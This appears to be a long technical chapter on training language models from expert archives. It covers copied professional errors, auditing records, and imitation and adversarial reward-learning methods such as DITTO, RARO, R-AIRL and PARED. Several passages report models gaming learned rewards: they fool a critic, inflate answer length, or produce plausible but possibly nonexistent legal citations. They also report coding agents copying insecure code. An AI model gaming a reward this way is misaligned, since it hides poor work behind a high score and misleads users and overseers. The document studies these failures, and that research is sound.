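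Doctors seem to adopt much of this behaviour from their surroundings. Molitor (2016), in *The Evolution of Physician Practice Styles*, studied cardiologists who moved between regions. For each percentage point of difference between the old and new regions' practice, a doctor's behaviour changed by 0.6 to 0.8 points in the first year, and then stayed there. A cardiologist who moved from a region where 40% of patients got some procedure to one where 60% did would therefore use it about 12 to 16 points more often. Molitor concludes that hospital capacity, colleagues' influence and other features of the environment explain 60% to 80% of regional differences. (Fear of liability, which varies with state law, may be another.)

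This matters for the majority vote because doctors at one hospital do not err independently. If the correlation between any two doctors' decisions is ρ, then n doctors give about as much information about the average as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 doctors give about as much information as nine independent ones. Even millions of notes from one hospital can therefore be a poor guide to whether that hospital's habits are sound.

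### A clause that few lawyers understood

Governments borrow from international investors by issuing sovereign bonds, whose contracts nearly always contain a *pari passu* ("on equal footing") clause. The clause ranks the bond equally with the government's other debts. For years lawyers copied it from contract to contract, thinking it harmless. Then Argentina persuaded most of its creditors to accept reduced payments, and in 2011 a federal court in New York held that the clause barred it from paying them without also paying the creditors who had refused. Much of the market rejected this interpretation. *Contractual Landmines* (Scott, Choi and Gulati, 2024) reports that the dispute ended in a settlement worth billions of dollars.

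According to Credit Slips' *Argentina's (not so) unusual pari passu clause* (2012), nearly half of the bonds issued in the 2000s had language functionally identical to Argentina's. Gulati and Scott (2012), in *The Three and a Half Minute Transaction*, found that in over 90% of later contracts, expensive lawyers made no attempt to clarify the clause. The title comes from a lawyer quoted in the opening chapter, *A Story of Sticky Boilerplate Begins in Brussels*, whose firm had software that let a junior colleague produce a contract in that time.

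Choi, Gulati and Scott (2017), in *Variation in Boilerplate*, later examined whether governments had chosen their different versions of the clause deliberately. They followed 691 bond offerings by 90 issuers. They reasoned that if the choices were deliberate, governments with Argentina's version would redraft it to restore its earlier meaning, and the others would leave theirs alone. Instead, governments with different versions moved to the oldest one.

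| Version of the clause | Share of offerings in 2011 | Share in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds rank equally (the oldest) | 22.6% | 69.4% |
| Bonds rank equally in right of payment (Argentina's) | 30.2% | 8.3% |
| Equal ranking, subject to the country's mandatory law | 47.2% | 21.5% |

Twelve of the changes removed the exception for local law, even though the exception gave the government more protection. Choi and colleagues conclude that the variations were mostly accidents of copying. Most of the changes followed meetings in October 2014 at which officials and lawyers tried to agree on a standard, so some governments may have dropped a version they had once chosen deliberately because they valued uniformity more. But it is hard to see why so many would give up useful protection if they had understood it.

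A model trained on the 2011 contracts and run at a low temperature would nearly always write the version with the local-law exception. Fewer than a quarter of the contracts used the version that became standard five years later, so the model would hardly ever write it.

The problem affects more than one clause. Scott and colleagues looked for 17 kinds of risky wording in 100 sovereign bonds issued between 2020 and 2022 and found at least one in every bond. This is partly because some of the wording came with the templates from the early 1990s, so using only recent contracts would not remove it.

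### Insecure code that models copy

Software flaws spread in a similar way, because programmers copy working code and models learn from the copies. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code by themselves, on 450 tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities. The instructions described what the program should do but did not mention security. Depending on the agent, the code worked in 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that both worked and resisted the known attack in only 25.1% of tasks.

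These tasks all involve places where programmers had already made mistakes, so the figure is weak evidence about code in general. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites an analysis of files on the code-sharing site GitHub that their authors had attributed to AI. The analysis found at least one detectable weakness in 12.1% of the files, with the highest rates in Python, although automatic detection misses some flaws.

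Security experts on Wu and colleagues' team reviewed 120 failed attempts and found that some models had reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the flaw. Adding a sentence that asked for secure code raised the success rate of three of the four models tested by 16 to 22 percentage points, and the fourth's by 1 point, but most tasks remained insecure. For 56% of the tasks in the main test, none of the six models produced secure working code, so a vote among them could not have found any.

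Agents also copy flaws from the project they are working on. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) isolated this effect with 20 tasks from real projects written in C and C++. Each agent did every task twice, once where similar code elsewhere in the project was secure and once where it was not. On average, the share of secure solutions was 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code was insecure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%.

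Sun and colleagues asked three agents to review their own vulnerable code. The agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases, and in 76.5% they explained that they had followed a similarly flawed part of the project. An explanation given afterwards may not describe the real cause, but the controlled comparison supports this one. Telling agents to be careful with existing code reduced the gap but didn't close it. In a separate set of web-application tasks, the warning also made agents copy less from secure examples, so it seems to have reduced copying in general.

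A model trained on good code can still copy a firm's bad habits from the files it reads at work, so cleaning the training data is only part of the developer's job.

### Comparing sites

A developer can look for local errors by comparing how often different hospitals, firms or teams do the same thing in similar cases. The comparison assumes that the cases are similar, but records often omit the facts needed to check. *Considering the full care pathway in regional variation in paediatric otitis media*, a Dutch study of children's ear infections, could not fully separate overtreatment from undertreatment because its data lacked details of how ill the children were and why doctors chose each treatment.

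Some differences are also due to chance. If a hospital sees 50 patients a year and prescribes a drug to 20% of them in the long run, its yearly rate will usually be between 9% and 31%. *Mapping and managing geographic variation in elective surgeries through user-friendly data presentation* recommends estimating the non-random part of the variation before showing it to health professionals.

Site averages can hide differences between individuals. Epstein and Nicholson, in *The Formation and Evolution of Physician Treatment Styles*, examined 12 years of births in Florida and found that caesarean rates varied two to three times as much between doctors in the same local market as between markets. A developer should also compare individual practitioners within each site.

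A developer can also hold out a whole site for testing. Suppose four hospitals give antibiotics for 10% of clean cuts and a fifth gives them for 90%. If the developer tests the model on randomly chosen records from all five, the training data will include the fifth hospital's habit, and a model that has learned to recognise that hospital's notes will score well by copying it. If the developer instead trains on the other four and tests on the fifth, the model will predict antibiotics for about 10% of the fifth hospital's patients, and the developer will see the disagreement. The developer can repeat this for each hospital.

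The disagreement does not show which hospitals are wrong, since the fifth may see more farm workers whose "clean" cuts were full of soil an hour earlier. And if all five hospitals prescribe for 90%, neither approach will reveal an error. To detect an error that a whole profession shares, we need evidence from outside its ordinary records, such as a clinical trial, a court ruling, an attack on the software or practice in another country.

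### Giving some experts more weight

Records from more accurate experts should count for more. When experts make errors independently and there are two possible answers, the best weight for an expert who is right with probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). An expert who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.4, so the first outweighs five experts like the second combined.

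The developer usually doesn't know p but can estimate it from the demonstrations. The developer provisionally treats the majority answer in each kind of case as right, scores each expert by how often they agree with it, and recalculates the answers using those scores as weights. The scores usually settle after several rounds of rescoring and recalculating. The method requires that several experts faced nearly the same decision in many cases, and that the experts are right more often than not.

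Estimating skill from agreement also requires the experts' errors to be mostly independent. If six of ten doctors share a mistaken habit in prescribing antibiotics, the first round treats the habit as correct and gives the four careful doctors low scores. Each further round gives their judgments less weight. To prevent this, the developer can estimate skill from a sample of cases that outside experts have verified, or from patients' outcomes where they are known.

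Modelling the shared errors may not be enough. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) estimates the reliability of language models without an answer key. Pairs of models agreed on errors 10 to 12 percentage points more often than expected by chance, even when they had different origins. Yet allowing for shared errors in the calculation did not improve accuracy, and in one set-up lowered it from 76.9% to between 76.2% and 76.4%. Human experts may differ from language models, but the result is a reason to test such a correction before relying on it.

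A simpler kind of reweighting gives every site equal weight, so that a large one doesn't dominate. Suppose one hospital contributes 8,000 records, 90% of which show a bad habit, and four others contribute 500 each, 10% of which show it. The habit appears in 74% of all records. With equal weight for each hospital, the habit's share falls to 26%, and a low-temperature model will usually avoid it. But each record from a small hospital now counts 16 times as much as one from the large hospital, so a single careless author there can do more damage. Equal weighting would also be a mistake if the large hospital were the specialist centre.

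Giving some answers more weight than others cannot recover a right answer that nobody gave. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, took 16 AI model responses to each of 150 competition mathematics questions. They found that when the majority was wrong, the right answer was often missing from all 16.

### Removing what later guidance overturned

Sometimes a profession discovers its own mistake and issues a new guideline, building code or security warning. A developer can then search older records for the rejected practice and stop the model from learning to write it. As with defensive content, it is better to exclude only the affected lines from the training loss and keep the rest of the record.

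This works only if the new guidance is right and applies to the case. A guideline for adults does not show that a children's doctor was wrong. The developer should also search records written after the change, since most lawyers kept using the *pari passu* clause unchanged after the court's ruling. In software, the developer should remove the code from before a security fix, along with any unfixed copies in other projects.

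### Investigating a rare practice

All these methods favour common practices, but a rare one may be right. Suppose that one hospital in 20 keeps patients overnight after a minor operation, while the rest send them home. The staff may be following an outdated rule, or they may have noticed a late complication that the others miss. Many of their patients may also live three hours away. The table shows what a developer might look for.

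| Question | Suggests an error | Suggests a better method | Suggests a local reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does it? | A few people with little experience of such cases | Those who handle the most or hardest cases | Nearly everyone at the site |
| When do they do it? | With no clear pattern | When a particular clinical risk is present | When the local condition applies, such as a long journey home |
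| What reason do they give? | None, or that they have always done it | Evidence that outside experts find convincing | A fact about the site that someone can check |

The second question is often the easiest to answer from records. For example, if they show that the hospital also keeps patients who live nearby, the mountain roads can't be the only reason it keeps patients.

Experts who change jobs also help show whether a practice comes from the person or the workplace. If a surgeon stops keeping patients overnight after moving to a city, the practice was probably due to the old hospital rather than a personal belief about the operation. But this does not prove that the practice suited the old hospital's patients, because the cardiologists in Molitor's study may have adopted local errors as readily as sensible local customs.

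Asking who benefits from a change also helps distinguish mistakes from deliberate choices. Scott and colleagues judged that changes in bond contracts were probably deliberate, or at least deliberately left in place, when they helped the government whose lawyers drafted them. They judged a change to be a mistake when it helped only investors who had no part in the drafting and might buy the bonds years later to contest a restructuring. Similarly, an engineer's unusually thick steel might be a slip if it serves no purpose, or a sensible allowance for rust if the building stands by the sea.

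If the practice is an error, the model should not learn to reproduce it. If it is a specialist's better method, the developer can give the specialist's records more weight and include the specialty in the input. If it responds to local conditions, the input needs to include those conditions. Otherwise the model may learn that one hospital keeps its patients overnight without learning that it does so because they have a long drive home, and give the wrong advice to a patient at another hospital who faces the same drive.

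## Training a model on demonstrations alone

After auditing the records and marking the doubtful parts, a developer can choose among several methods of training on the rest that don't require experts to compare answers. These methods differ mainly in how they use the model's own answers. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't use them. Other methods treat them as examples of worse work, or train a second model, called a critic, to distinguish them from the experts' answers.

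### Fine-tuning outside familiar situations

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer sets some records aside, trains the model on the rest for a few passes, and keeps the version that does best on the records set aside. This costs less than any of the alternatives, most of which start with it.

The distributional shift described earlier does more damage on longer tasks. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, cite theoretical work in which the worst-case error grows with the square of the task's length. Suppose a model makes a series of decisions about one patient and gets 1% of them wrong as long as the situation resembles the archive. In the worst case, every decision after the first mistake is also wrong. We would then expect 2.0 wrong decisions out of 20, and 7.2 out of 40. If the model recovered immediately after each mistake, the figures would be 0.2 and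 0.4. Real models fall in between. The problem is minor for a model that drafts a single clause, but serious for an agent that edits a program for hours.

Fine-tuning also teaches a model little about how to reach an answer, because most records contain only the answer. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, fine-tuned a small model on solutions to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. The share of puzzles the model solved rose from 2.0% to 40.7%, but it did no better when allowed 4,096 tokens of working than when allowed 256. On DeepMath, a set of harder mathematics problems, their largest model scored 44.2% before fine-tuning and 42.3% after.

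Training on archives in which every case ends the same way causes another kind of failure. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a model that learned only from counterexamples to false claims lost its ability to recognise true theorems. Reinforcement learning with a program that checked the answers restored that ability. In engineering archives, nearly every calculation ends in a pass, so a model trained on them could lose the ability to recognise designs that should fail.

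Fine-tuning works best when there are only a few good ways to respond. Sun and van der Schaar trained small models on demonstrations written by GPT-4. The fine-tuned model scored higher than GPT-4 on a task that called for harmless answers, where responses varied little, but lower on a task that called for helpful answers, where they varied more.

### Assuming that the expert's answer is better

Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024) introduced DITTO, short for Demonstration ITerated Task Optimization, in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* for cases where a person can supply fewer than ten examples. The method assumes that the expert's answer is better than anything the model writes, so it gets comparisons without anyone having to judge the answers.

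The training step is direct preference optimization, which learns from comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. It scores an answer y to a task x by how much more likely the model has become to write it:

r(y) = α log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here π is the model during training, π₀ is a fixed earlier version, and α is a constant that sets the scale. The loss for each comparison comes from the Bradley-Terry formula:

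loss = −log [1 / (1 + exp(−(r(better) − r(worse))))]

Training can reduce this loss by making the better answer more likely or the worse one less likely. Supervised fine-tuning does only the first.

1. Fine-tune the model briefly on the demonstrations. This version becomes π₀.
2. Have the current model write several answers to each task in the demonstrations.
3. Build a set of comparisons. In 70% of them, the expert's answer beats one from the current model. In 20%, it beats one from an earlier version. In the remaining 10%, a later version's answer beats an earlier version's.
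4. Train on the comparisons and return to step 2.

Shaikh and colleagues trained a separate model for each of 20 authors, using seven of the author's emails, blog posts or news articles. GPT-4 then judged which of two generated texts was closer to the author's real writing. DITTO won 77% of its comparisons on average, and supervised fine-tuning won 65%. In another test, 16 people each supplied four emails and later chose between new ones without knowing which method had produced them. DITTO won 68.8% of the time, fine-tuning won 55.5%, and GPT-4 with instructions written by the participants won 46.9%.

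The model has to keep writing new answers during training. When Shaikh and colleagues collected all the worse answers at the start, the win rate in one test fell from 70.1% to 57.3%. Performance also declined after about six rounds, probably because the model had begun to memorise its few examples.

DITTO assumes that an expert's demonstration is better than the model's own answer. For emails, this is true almost by definition, because the writers are the authority on how their own emails should sound. A doctor does not have the same authority over whether a cut needs antibiotics. If the archive contains a needless prescription and the model correctly leaves it out, DITTO labels the model's answer as worse and trains the model away from it. This will happen more often as models improve.

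The automatic labels could still be more accurate than labels a developer pays for. In the legal study by Yang and colleagues, a single lawyer's comparison matched the intended order about 67% of the time. DITTO's labels would be more accurate than that wherever the expert's answer is better than the model's in more than 67% of cases. But different lawyers' mistakes partly cancel out, whereas a bad habit shared by the experts makes DITTO's labels wrong in the same way each time.

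### Rewarding whatever fine-tuning changed

Another way to use the model's answers is to train a critic that estimates the probability D that a given answer came from an expert. If experts give an answer with frequency e and the model gives it with frequency m, a perfect critic outputs D = e / (e + m). The usual reward is then

r = log D − log(1 − D) = log(e / m)

The reward is positive for anything experts do more often than the model, and negative for anything they do less often.

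Sun and van der Schaar warn that a critic trained this way may learn to detect who wrote an answer instead of how good it is. Experts and models choose different verbs and lay out their answers differently, and a critic can identify the author from such details alone. Sun and van der Schaar therefore train the critic on answers from two versions of the same model, counting those written after fine-tuning as good and those written before it as bad. The two versions write similarly, so more of the difference between their answers should come from what the demonstrations taught.

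They used this reward for best-of-N selection, in which the fine-tuned model writes N answers and the reward picks one. GPT-4 judged the results.

| Task | Opponent | Selected answer won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless answers | Fine-tuned model without selection | 67.7% | 14.7% | 17.6% |
| Harmless answers | Selection by a reward model trained on comparisons | 42.2% | 35.1% | 22.7% |
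| Helpful answers | Fine-tuned model without selection | 93.2% | 3.9% | 2.9% |
| Helpful answers | Selection by a reward model trained on comparisons | 31.8% | 29.8% | 38.3% |

A reward learned from demonstrations did about as well as one learned from comparisons. But GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged the answers, so it may have favoured answers that resembled its own.

This reward pushes the model further in whatever direction fine-tuning moved it. Suppose fine-tuning on hospital notes raised the share of answers with a needless scan from 5% to 10%, the rate in the notes. The reward for including the scan is then log(0.10/0.05), or about 0.7. If nothing else distinguished the answers, the one with the highest reward would include a scan whenever the model wrote at least one such answer. With 16 answers, that would happen 81% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶).

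Selection leaves the model unchanged. Zeng and colleagues instead alternate between improving the reward and retraining the model to score well on it, with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned version. They choose the reward so that the model trained on it gives the demonstrations the highest probability. Their method compared well with fine-tuning on general summarising and chat data. They also prove a bound on the error that comes from a limited number of demonstrations, and this bound halves when the number of demonstrations quadruples. The bound measures how well the sample represents the experts' behaviour, so collecting more records doesn't correct the experts' mistakes.

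### Training a critic and a model together

A fixed critic becomes less useful as the model changes, because the model can find answers that score well without being good. Adversarial methods therefore keep training the critic along with the model. The critic learns to distinguish the model's answers from experts' answers, and the model learns to write answers that the critic classifies as an expert's.

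Cai and colleagues' version is RARO, or Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization. Like supervised fine-tuning, it aims to make the expert's answer likely, but the model reasons before it answers. Countless lines of reasoning can lead to the same answer, so nobody can add up their probabilities to calculate the fine-tuning loss directly. Cai and colleagues show that a learned reward can serve the same objective if each update to the reward raises the scores of expert answers and lowers the scores of the model's answers.

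1. The model makes 16 attempts at each question, reasoning first and then answering.
2. The critic receives the question, the expert's answer and one of the model's answers. It reasons about them and either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie.
3. Both receive the rewards in the table below.
4. Training makes above-average attempts more likely, again with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

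| Critic's verdict | Reward for the critic | Reward for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Picks the model's answer | 0 | 1 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |

A single language model both produces the answers and acts as the critic. About half of the critic's examples come from a store of past answers, so that it can still detect tricks used earlier in training.

The reward for a tie solves a problem that appears when the model gets good. If the two answers are equally good, a critic that has to choose one can only guess, and the model's reward becomes a coin toss. With a tie worth 0.55, the critic does best to declare one whenever it is less than 55% sure. The model then gets a steady 0.6 for matching the expert, instead of 1 or 0 at random. After about 150 training steps on DeepMath, the critic called a tie roughly 70% of the time. Without the option, accuracy for the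 smallest model fell from 41.3% to 38.6%. (For poetry, Cai and colleagues set the critic's tie reward to 0.5.)

The results below are for the largest model in the main test of each task. A verifier is a program that marks answers right or wrong. GPT-5 judged the poems.

| Task | Before training | Best alternative without a verifier | RARO | Gain | Training with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
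| Countdown, puzzles solved | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 13.7 points | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, problems solved | 44.2% | 49.3% | 57.5% | 8.2 points | 66.2% |
| Poetry, wins against a published poem | 1.2% | 5.9% | 25.0% | 19.1 points | No verifier exists |

RARO's accuracy on Countdown also rose with more reasoning, from 33.1% with 256 tokens to 61.3% with 4,096. The model learned to try another combination when one failed.

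The two mathematical tasks favoured RARO because matching the expert meant being right. GPT-5 wrote the Countdown solutions, and Cai and colleagues discarded every puzzle it could not solve. The DeepMath demonstrations were reference answers. Nobody can assume that matching old contracts also means being right. Poetry is closer to professional work because a good poem can take many forms, and on that task the model lost to the published poem three times out of four.

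RARO can also fail during training. On poetry, the rewards for the critic and the model oscillated, and so did quality, although it rose overall. Without the store of past answers, the model cycled through old ways of fooling the critic that the critic no longer detected, until the critic judged every comparison a tie. The critic writes out reasons for its verdicts, but Cai and colleagues could not extract a stable set of criteria from them. Each training step took 15% to 32% longer than with a verifier, and RARO also needed more steps.

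*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) describes a simpler arrangement. Its critic receives one answer at a time, without the reasoning, and the model's reward is the critic's estimate of the probability that the answer came from the reference set. The method deliberately slows the critic's learning, because if the critic can always identify the model's answers, every attempt gets almost no reward and the model cannot learn which was best.

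### Making style less useful to the critic

A critic that compares expert text with model text can still tell them apart by their style. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) addresses this by changing what counts as a good or bad example. Its method, R-AIRL (Reasoning Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning), uses demonstrations that contain the expert's reasoning as well as the final answer.

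| Author | Good examples | Bad examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | The original reasoning | The same reasoning with errors added, or reasoning written to support a wrong answer |
| Model | Reasoning that reaches the expert's answer | Reasoning that reaches a different answer |

Both sides contain text in both styles, so the critic has to distinguish them by something other than style. For arithmetic problems, the researchers corrupted the expert's reasoning by changing numbers and signs. For multiple-choice medical questions, they had ChatGPT write plausible reasoning for each wrong option.

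The critic first trains alone for 250 steps, then gets three updates for every update to the model. It can score the reasoning at the last token only, at every fifteenth token or at every token. More frequent scores give more detailed feedback but also more chances for the critic to be wrong. On one set of arithmetic problems, the same model reached 85.8% with a single score at the end and 38.4% with a score at every token.

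R-AIRL beat supervised fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset. That count uses the best of three scoring frequencies for each combination, so it somewhat overstates R-AIRL's advantage. The largest gains were in arithmetic. The two methods were much closer on the medical data, for which the results shown here use a single score at the end.

| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | R-AIRL | Training with an answer key |
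|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4% | 67.1% | 69.2% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 79.5% | 77.6% | 82.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 67.4% | 68.9% | 71.8% |

R-AIRL did better with two of the three models, but each figure has a margin of error of at least 2 points, so chance could explain all three differences. The questions came from American and Indian medical examinations. ChatGPT wrote the demonstrations and doctors checked their quality, so the experiment provides little evidence about learning from notes on real patients.

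The critic is also useful after training. Using it to choose among 16 answers to each medical question raised accuracy by 0.1 to 5.8 points over a random choice. In arithmetic solutions containing one planted error, the critic's score fell most sharply near the error in up to 86.1% of cases, compared with about 56% by chance. A reviewer could use such a drop to decide which step of a long calculation to check first.

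Fanconi and colleagues used arithmetic problems and a smaller model to test their methods for keeping the reward from depending on style. They measured how strongly the reward correlated with correct answers and with formatting.

| Training examples for the critic | Correlation with correctness | Correlation with format |
|---|---|---|
| Expert text good, model text bad | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Good and bad decided by agreement with the expert's answer, plus corrupted expert reasoning | 0.54 | 0.11 |

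With the simple split, the reward followed format more closely than correctness. Most of the improvement came from sorting the model's reasoning by its answer, which alone raised the reward's correlation with correctness to 0.47 and the model's accuracy from 31% to 56%. Adding corrupted reasoning left accuracy almost unchanged but increased the benefit of choosing among 16 answers from 8 points to 18.

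Corruption works because it produces text that sounds like the expert but is wrong. It can't expose an error the experts share, because R-AIRL defines "wrong" as disagreeing with the expert. Suppose the demonstrations give antibiotics for every clean, shallow cut, though these cuts don't need them. If the model reasons that a cut should be left alone, R-AIRL treats that reasoning as a bad example. The corruption step reinforces the error, because ChatGPT receives "antibiotics" as the correct answer and writes a persuasive argument for each alternative, including "no antibiotics". The critic then learns to give that argument a low score.

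### A reward that people can read

The critics described so far are language models, and nobody can list what they reward. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) presents PARED (Projected Alignment Reward Estimated from Demonstrations), which is somewhat less powerful but has a reward that a developer can inspect. Despite the paper's title, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the demonstrations.

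PARED reduces each answer to eight numbers, including its length, how much of it concerns each of several topics, and scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model. The critic is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability that the answer came from an expert. The inputs are the eight numbers, their squares and the product of every pair, which makes 44 weights. The reward is the logarithm of the probability. During training, the developer regularly refits the weights to the model's latest answers.

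Wiliński and colleagues trained a small model on 4,000 demonstrations of how to answer adults and children. They then used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to compare the trained model's answers with the original model's.

| Training | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|
| PARED alone | 72.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning alone | 79.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then direct preference optimization | 82.0% |
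| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED with fixed weights | 58.1% |

PARED therefore worked best as a second stage. With a different model, it again improved on fine-tuning (61.8% against 50.1%), but simply rewarding the helpfulness and harmlessness scores did better, at 75.9%. All these figures come from a single AI judge, which may have favored some of the same features that PARED rewards.

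The last row of the table shows why readable weights are useful. When Wiliński and colleagues fixed the weights before training, the model's average answer grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, while the demonstrations averaged 532. The critic came to rate the model's answers as more expert-like than the experts' answers. Both length and length squared had positive weights, so the model could score higher by writing more. Refitting the weights kept answers near 648 tokens. Leaving length out of the features also worked, with win rates of 84.6% when they refitted the weights and 83.7% when they did not.

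A law firm could base the reward on features such as the number of hedges, the share of citations that a database confirms, and whether the memo answers the client's question. If "number of hedges" got a large positive weight, a partner could see it and remove the feature. But the firm would get no warning about anything it had not thought to measure. In medicine, a reward without a feature for antibiotics can't directly encourage needless antibiotic prescriptions, but it also can't correct a model that learned to write them during fine-tuning.

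### What all these methods reward

Many adversarial methods concentrate on what experts do most often, whereas supervised fine-tuning is mass-covering, meaning that it pushes the model to cover everything the experts do. But adversarial methods also succeed fully only when the model behaves exactly as the experts do. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the model would still order needless scans as often as the experts do.

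Before it gets there, a critic can give the most reward to the least important differences. The frequencies in this table are invented, and the reward is log(e / m) for a critic that looks at one feature at a time.

| Feature of a discharge letter | In experts' letters (e) | In the model's letters (m) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 90% | 85% | 0.06 |
| Needless antibiotics | 80% | 40% | 0.69 |
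| A warning that mainly protects the doctor | 60% | 20% | 1.10 |
| The hospital's standard closing line | 95% | 5% | 2.94 |

Training rewards the closing line about 50 times as much as the correct diagnosis, because the model already gets most diagnoses right and hardly ever writes the closing line. The reward for style shrinks as the model adopts it, so a long training run may eventually teach the model the correct diagnosis, but by then it will also have learned to include the protective warning and the antibiotics.

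In *Better Call Reward* (2026), researchers deliberately rewarded a model for surface features of legal writing, such as citations and formal, wordy prose. The model filled all the space it had and left no room for the line that was supposed to contain its answer, which accounted for the whole fall in accuracy. Every case name extracted from its answers to unseen questions looked plausible in form, so only a search of a legal database could have shown which cases existed. The researchers wrote this reward by hand, but a critic trained on briefs could easily learn to reward the same features.

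Developers can reduce the problem in three ways. The first is to convert both answers to a standard form, such as a list of decisions with reasons, before the critic receives them. This removes most of the house style but leaves the decisions.

The developer also has to carry over the marks from the audit. The critic reads the whole note, including any suspect scan that was left out of the fine-tuning loss, so the developer has to remove such content from both the expert's answer and the model's. If scans were removed only from the expert's notes, the critic would learn to treat any scan as a sign of the model, and the model would stop ordering scans that patients need.

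A third approach is to add a reward for correct answers wherever they can be checked. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) combines a critic trained on demonstrations with a verifier. For a beam calculation, the verifier could check the arithmetic and the building-code limits while the critic rewarded a layout that engineers find easy to follow. The verifier would catch an error even if every engineer in the archive had made it, but only in the parts of the work it checks.

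### Tests on real professional records

None of the experiments above trained DITTO, RARO, R-AIRL, PARED or Sun and van der Schaar's reward on clinical notes, contracts, briefs or engineering calculations.

| Method | Who wrote the demonstrations |
|---|---|
| DITTO | People, in real emails, blog posts and news articles |
| Sun and van der Schaar's reward | GPT-4 |
| RARO | GPT-5 for Countdown, a mathematics dataset's reference answers, and published poets |
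| R-AIRL | People for school arithmetic, and language models for medicine and other subjects |
| PARED | GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 |

DITTO comes closest, since a news article is professional work, but its test measured whether the model sounded like the journalist, not whether its articles were accurate.

*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to train a language model on records of how clinicians treated sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Given a written description of the patient's state, the model proposes treatments, and a separate value model, trained on what later happened to patients, helps choose among them. The researchers therefore used imitation to find plausible treatments but did not rely on it to identify the best one. They trained the part that writes explanations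 separately, so that learning to sound like a clinician could not change which treatments the model proposed. That part writes its explanation after the treatment is chosen, so the explanation is not evidence of why the system chose it.

*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) derives a reward from written accounts such as discharge summaries, a use of clinical text it describes as largely unexplored. Because those summaries describe how the patient responded, the reward includes some information beyond the doctor's choices.

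The evidence so far for using the more complex methods on professional archives comes from mathematics, exam questions, chat and poetry. A hospital or firm should fine-tune a model first, then test any further method against that model on cases that outside experts have verified. If the new model resembles the records more closely but gets no more of the verified cases right, it has probably learned only the organization's style.

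### Choosing a method

| Method | What it needs | What it yields | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Demonstrations and modest computing | A model that answers much as the experts did | First in every project, and alone for short tasks with few good answers |
| DITTO | As few as four to seven examples from one person | A model that writes like that person | When the person's own taste defines a good answer, as in letters and memos |
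| Sun and van der Schaar's reward | Demonstrations, and the model before and after fine-tuning | A score for picking the best of several answers | When the fine-tuned model's answers vary in quality and adversarial training costs too much |
| RARO | Tens of thousands of questions with trustworthy answers, and heavy computing | A model that reasons before answering, and a critic that ranks its answers | When the recorded answers are reliable but the reasoning is missing |
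| R-AIRL | Demonstrations with reasoning and a final answer that software can compare | A trained model, and a score that helps locate errors in its reasoning | When experts wrote down their reasoning and reviewers need help finding mistakes |
| PARED | Demonstrations and a short list of measurable features | A reward whose weights people can read | After fine-tuning, when someone has to approve what the model learns to pursue |
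| A critic combined with a verifier | Demonstrations and a reliable check for correctness | A model that learns from the experts' manner and from the check | For calculations, code and other work where a program can detect errors |

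## Drawing comparisons and criteria out of the records

The methods described so far have a model write the worse answers. Many archives already contain worse answers, because professionals check and correct one another's work. When a partner marks up an associate's contract, for example, the firm usually keeps both versions. If the partner's version is better, the firm already has a pairwise comparison that it would otherwise have to buy.

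### Judgments already in the archive

Professionals revise work for many reasons, and only some of them concern quality.

| Record | Who judged what | What else could explain the change |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked changes in a contract | A senior lawyer judged a colleague's draft, or the other side's lawyer judged whether their client could accept it | A negotiating concession, or the senior lawyer's taste |
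| Reversal on appeal | A higher court judged a lower court's ruling | A change in the law since the ruling |
| Second reading of a scan | Another radiologist judged the same images | A newer scan, or more information about the patient |
| Amended clinical note | Usually the author judged their own note | A late test result, a query about billing, or a complaint |
| Rejected code change | The people who maintain the program judged a proposed change | Somebody else had already fixed the bug, or the author gave up |
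| Engineering change order (an instruction to alter an approved design) | An engineer or client judged the design | A discontinued part, a price rise, or a client who wanted something different |

A revision supports a comparison only if both versions respond to the same situation and serve the same aim. Suppose a doctor writes "probably viral, no antibiotics" on Monday. On Tuesday the laboratory finds bacteria in the patient's blood, and the doctor amends the plan to start antibiotics. Monday's plan may well have been right on Monday. The developer should store the two plans as separate demonstrations with different inputs, because a comparison that marks Monday's plan as worse would train the model to prescribe antibiotics before the result arrives.

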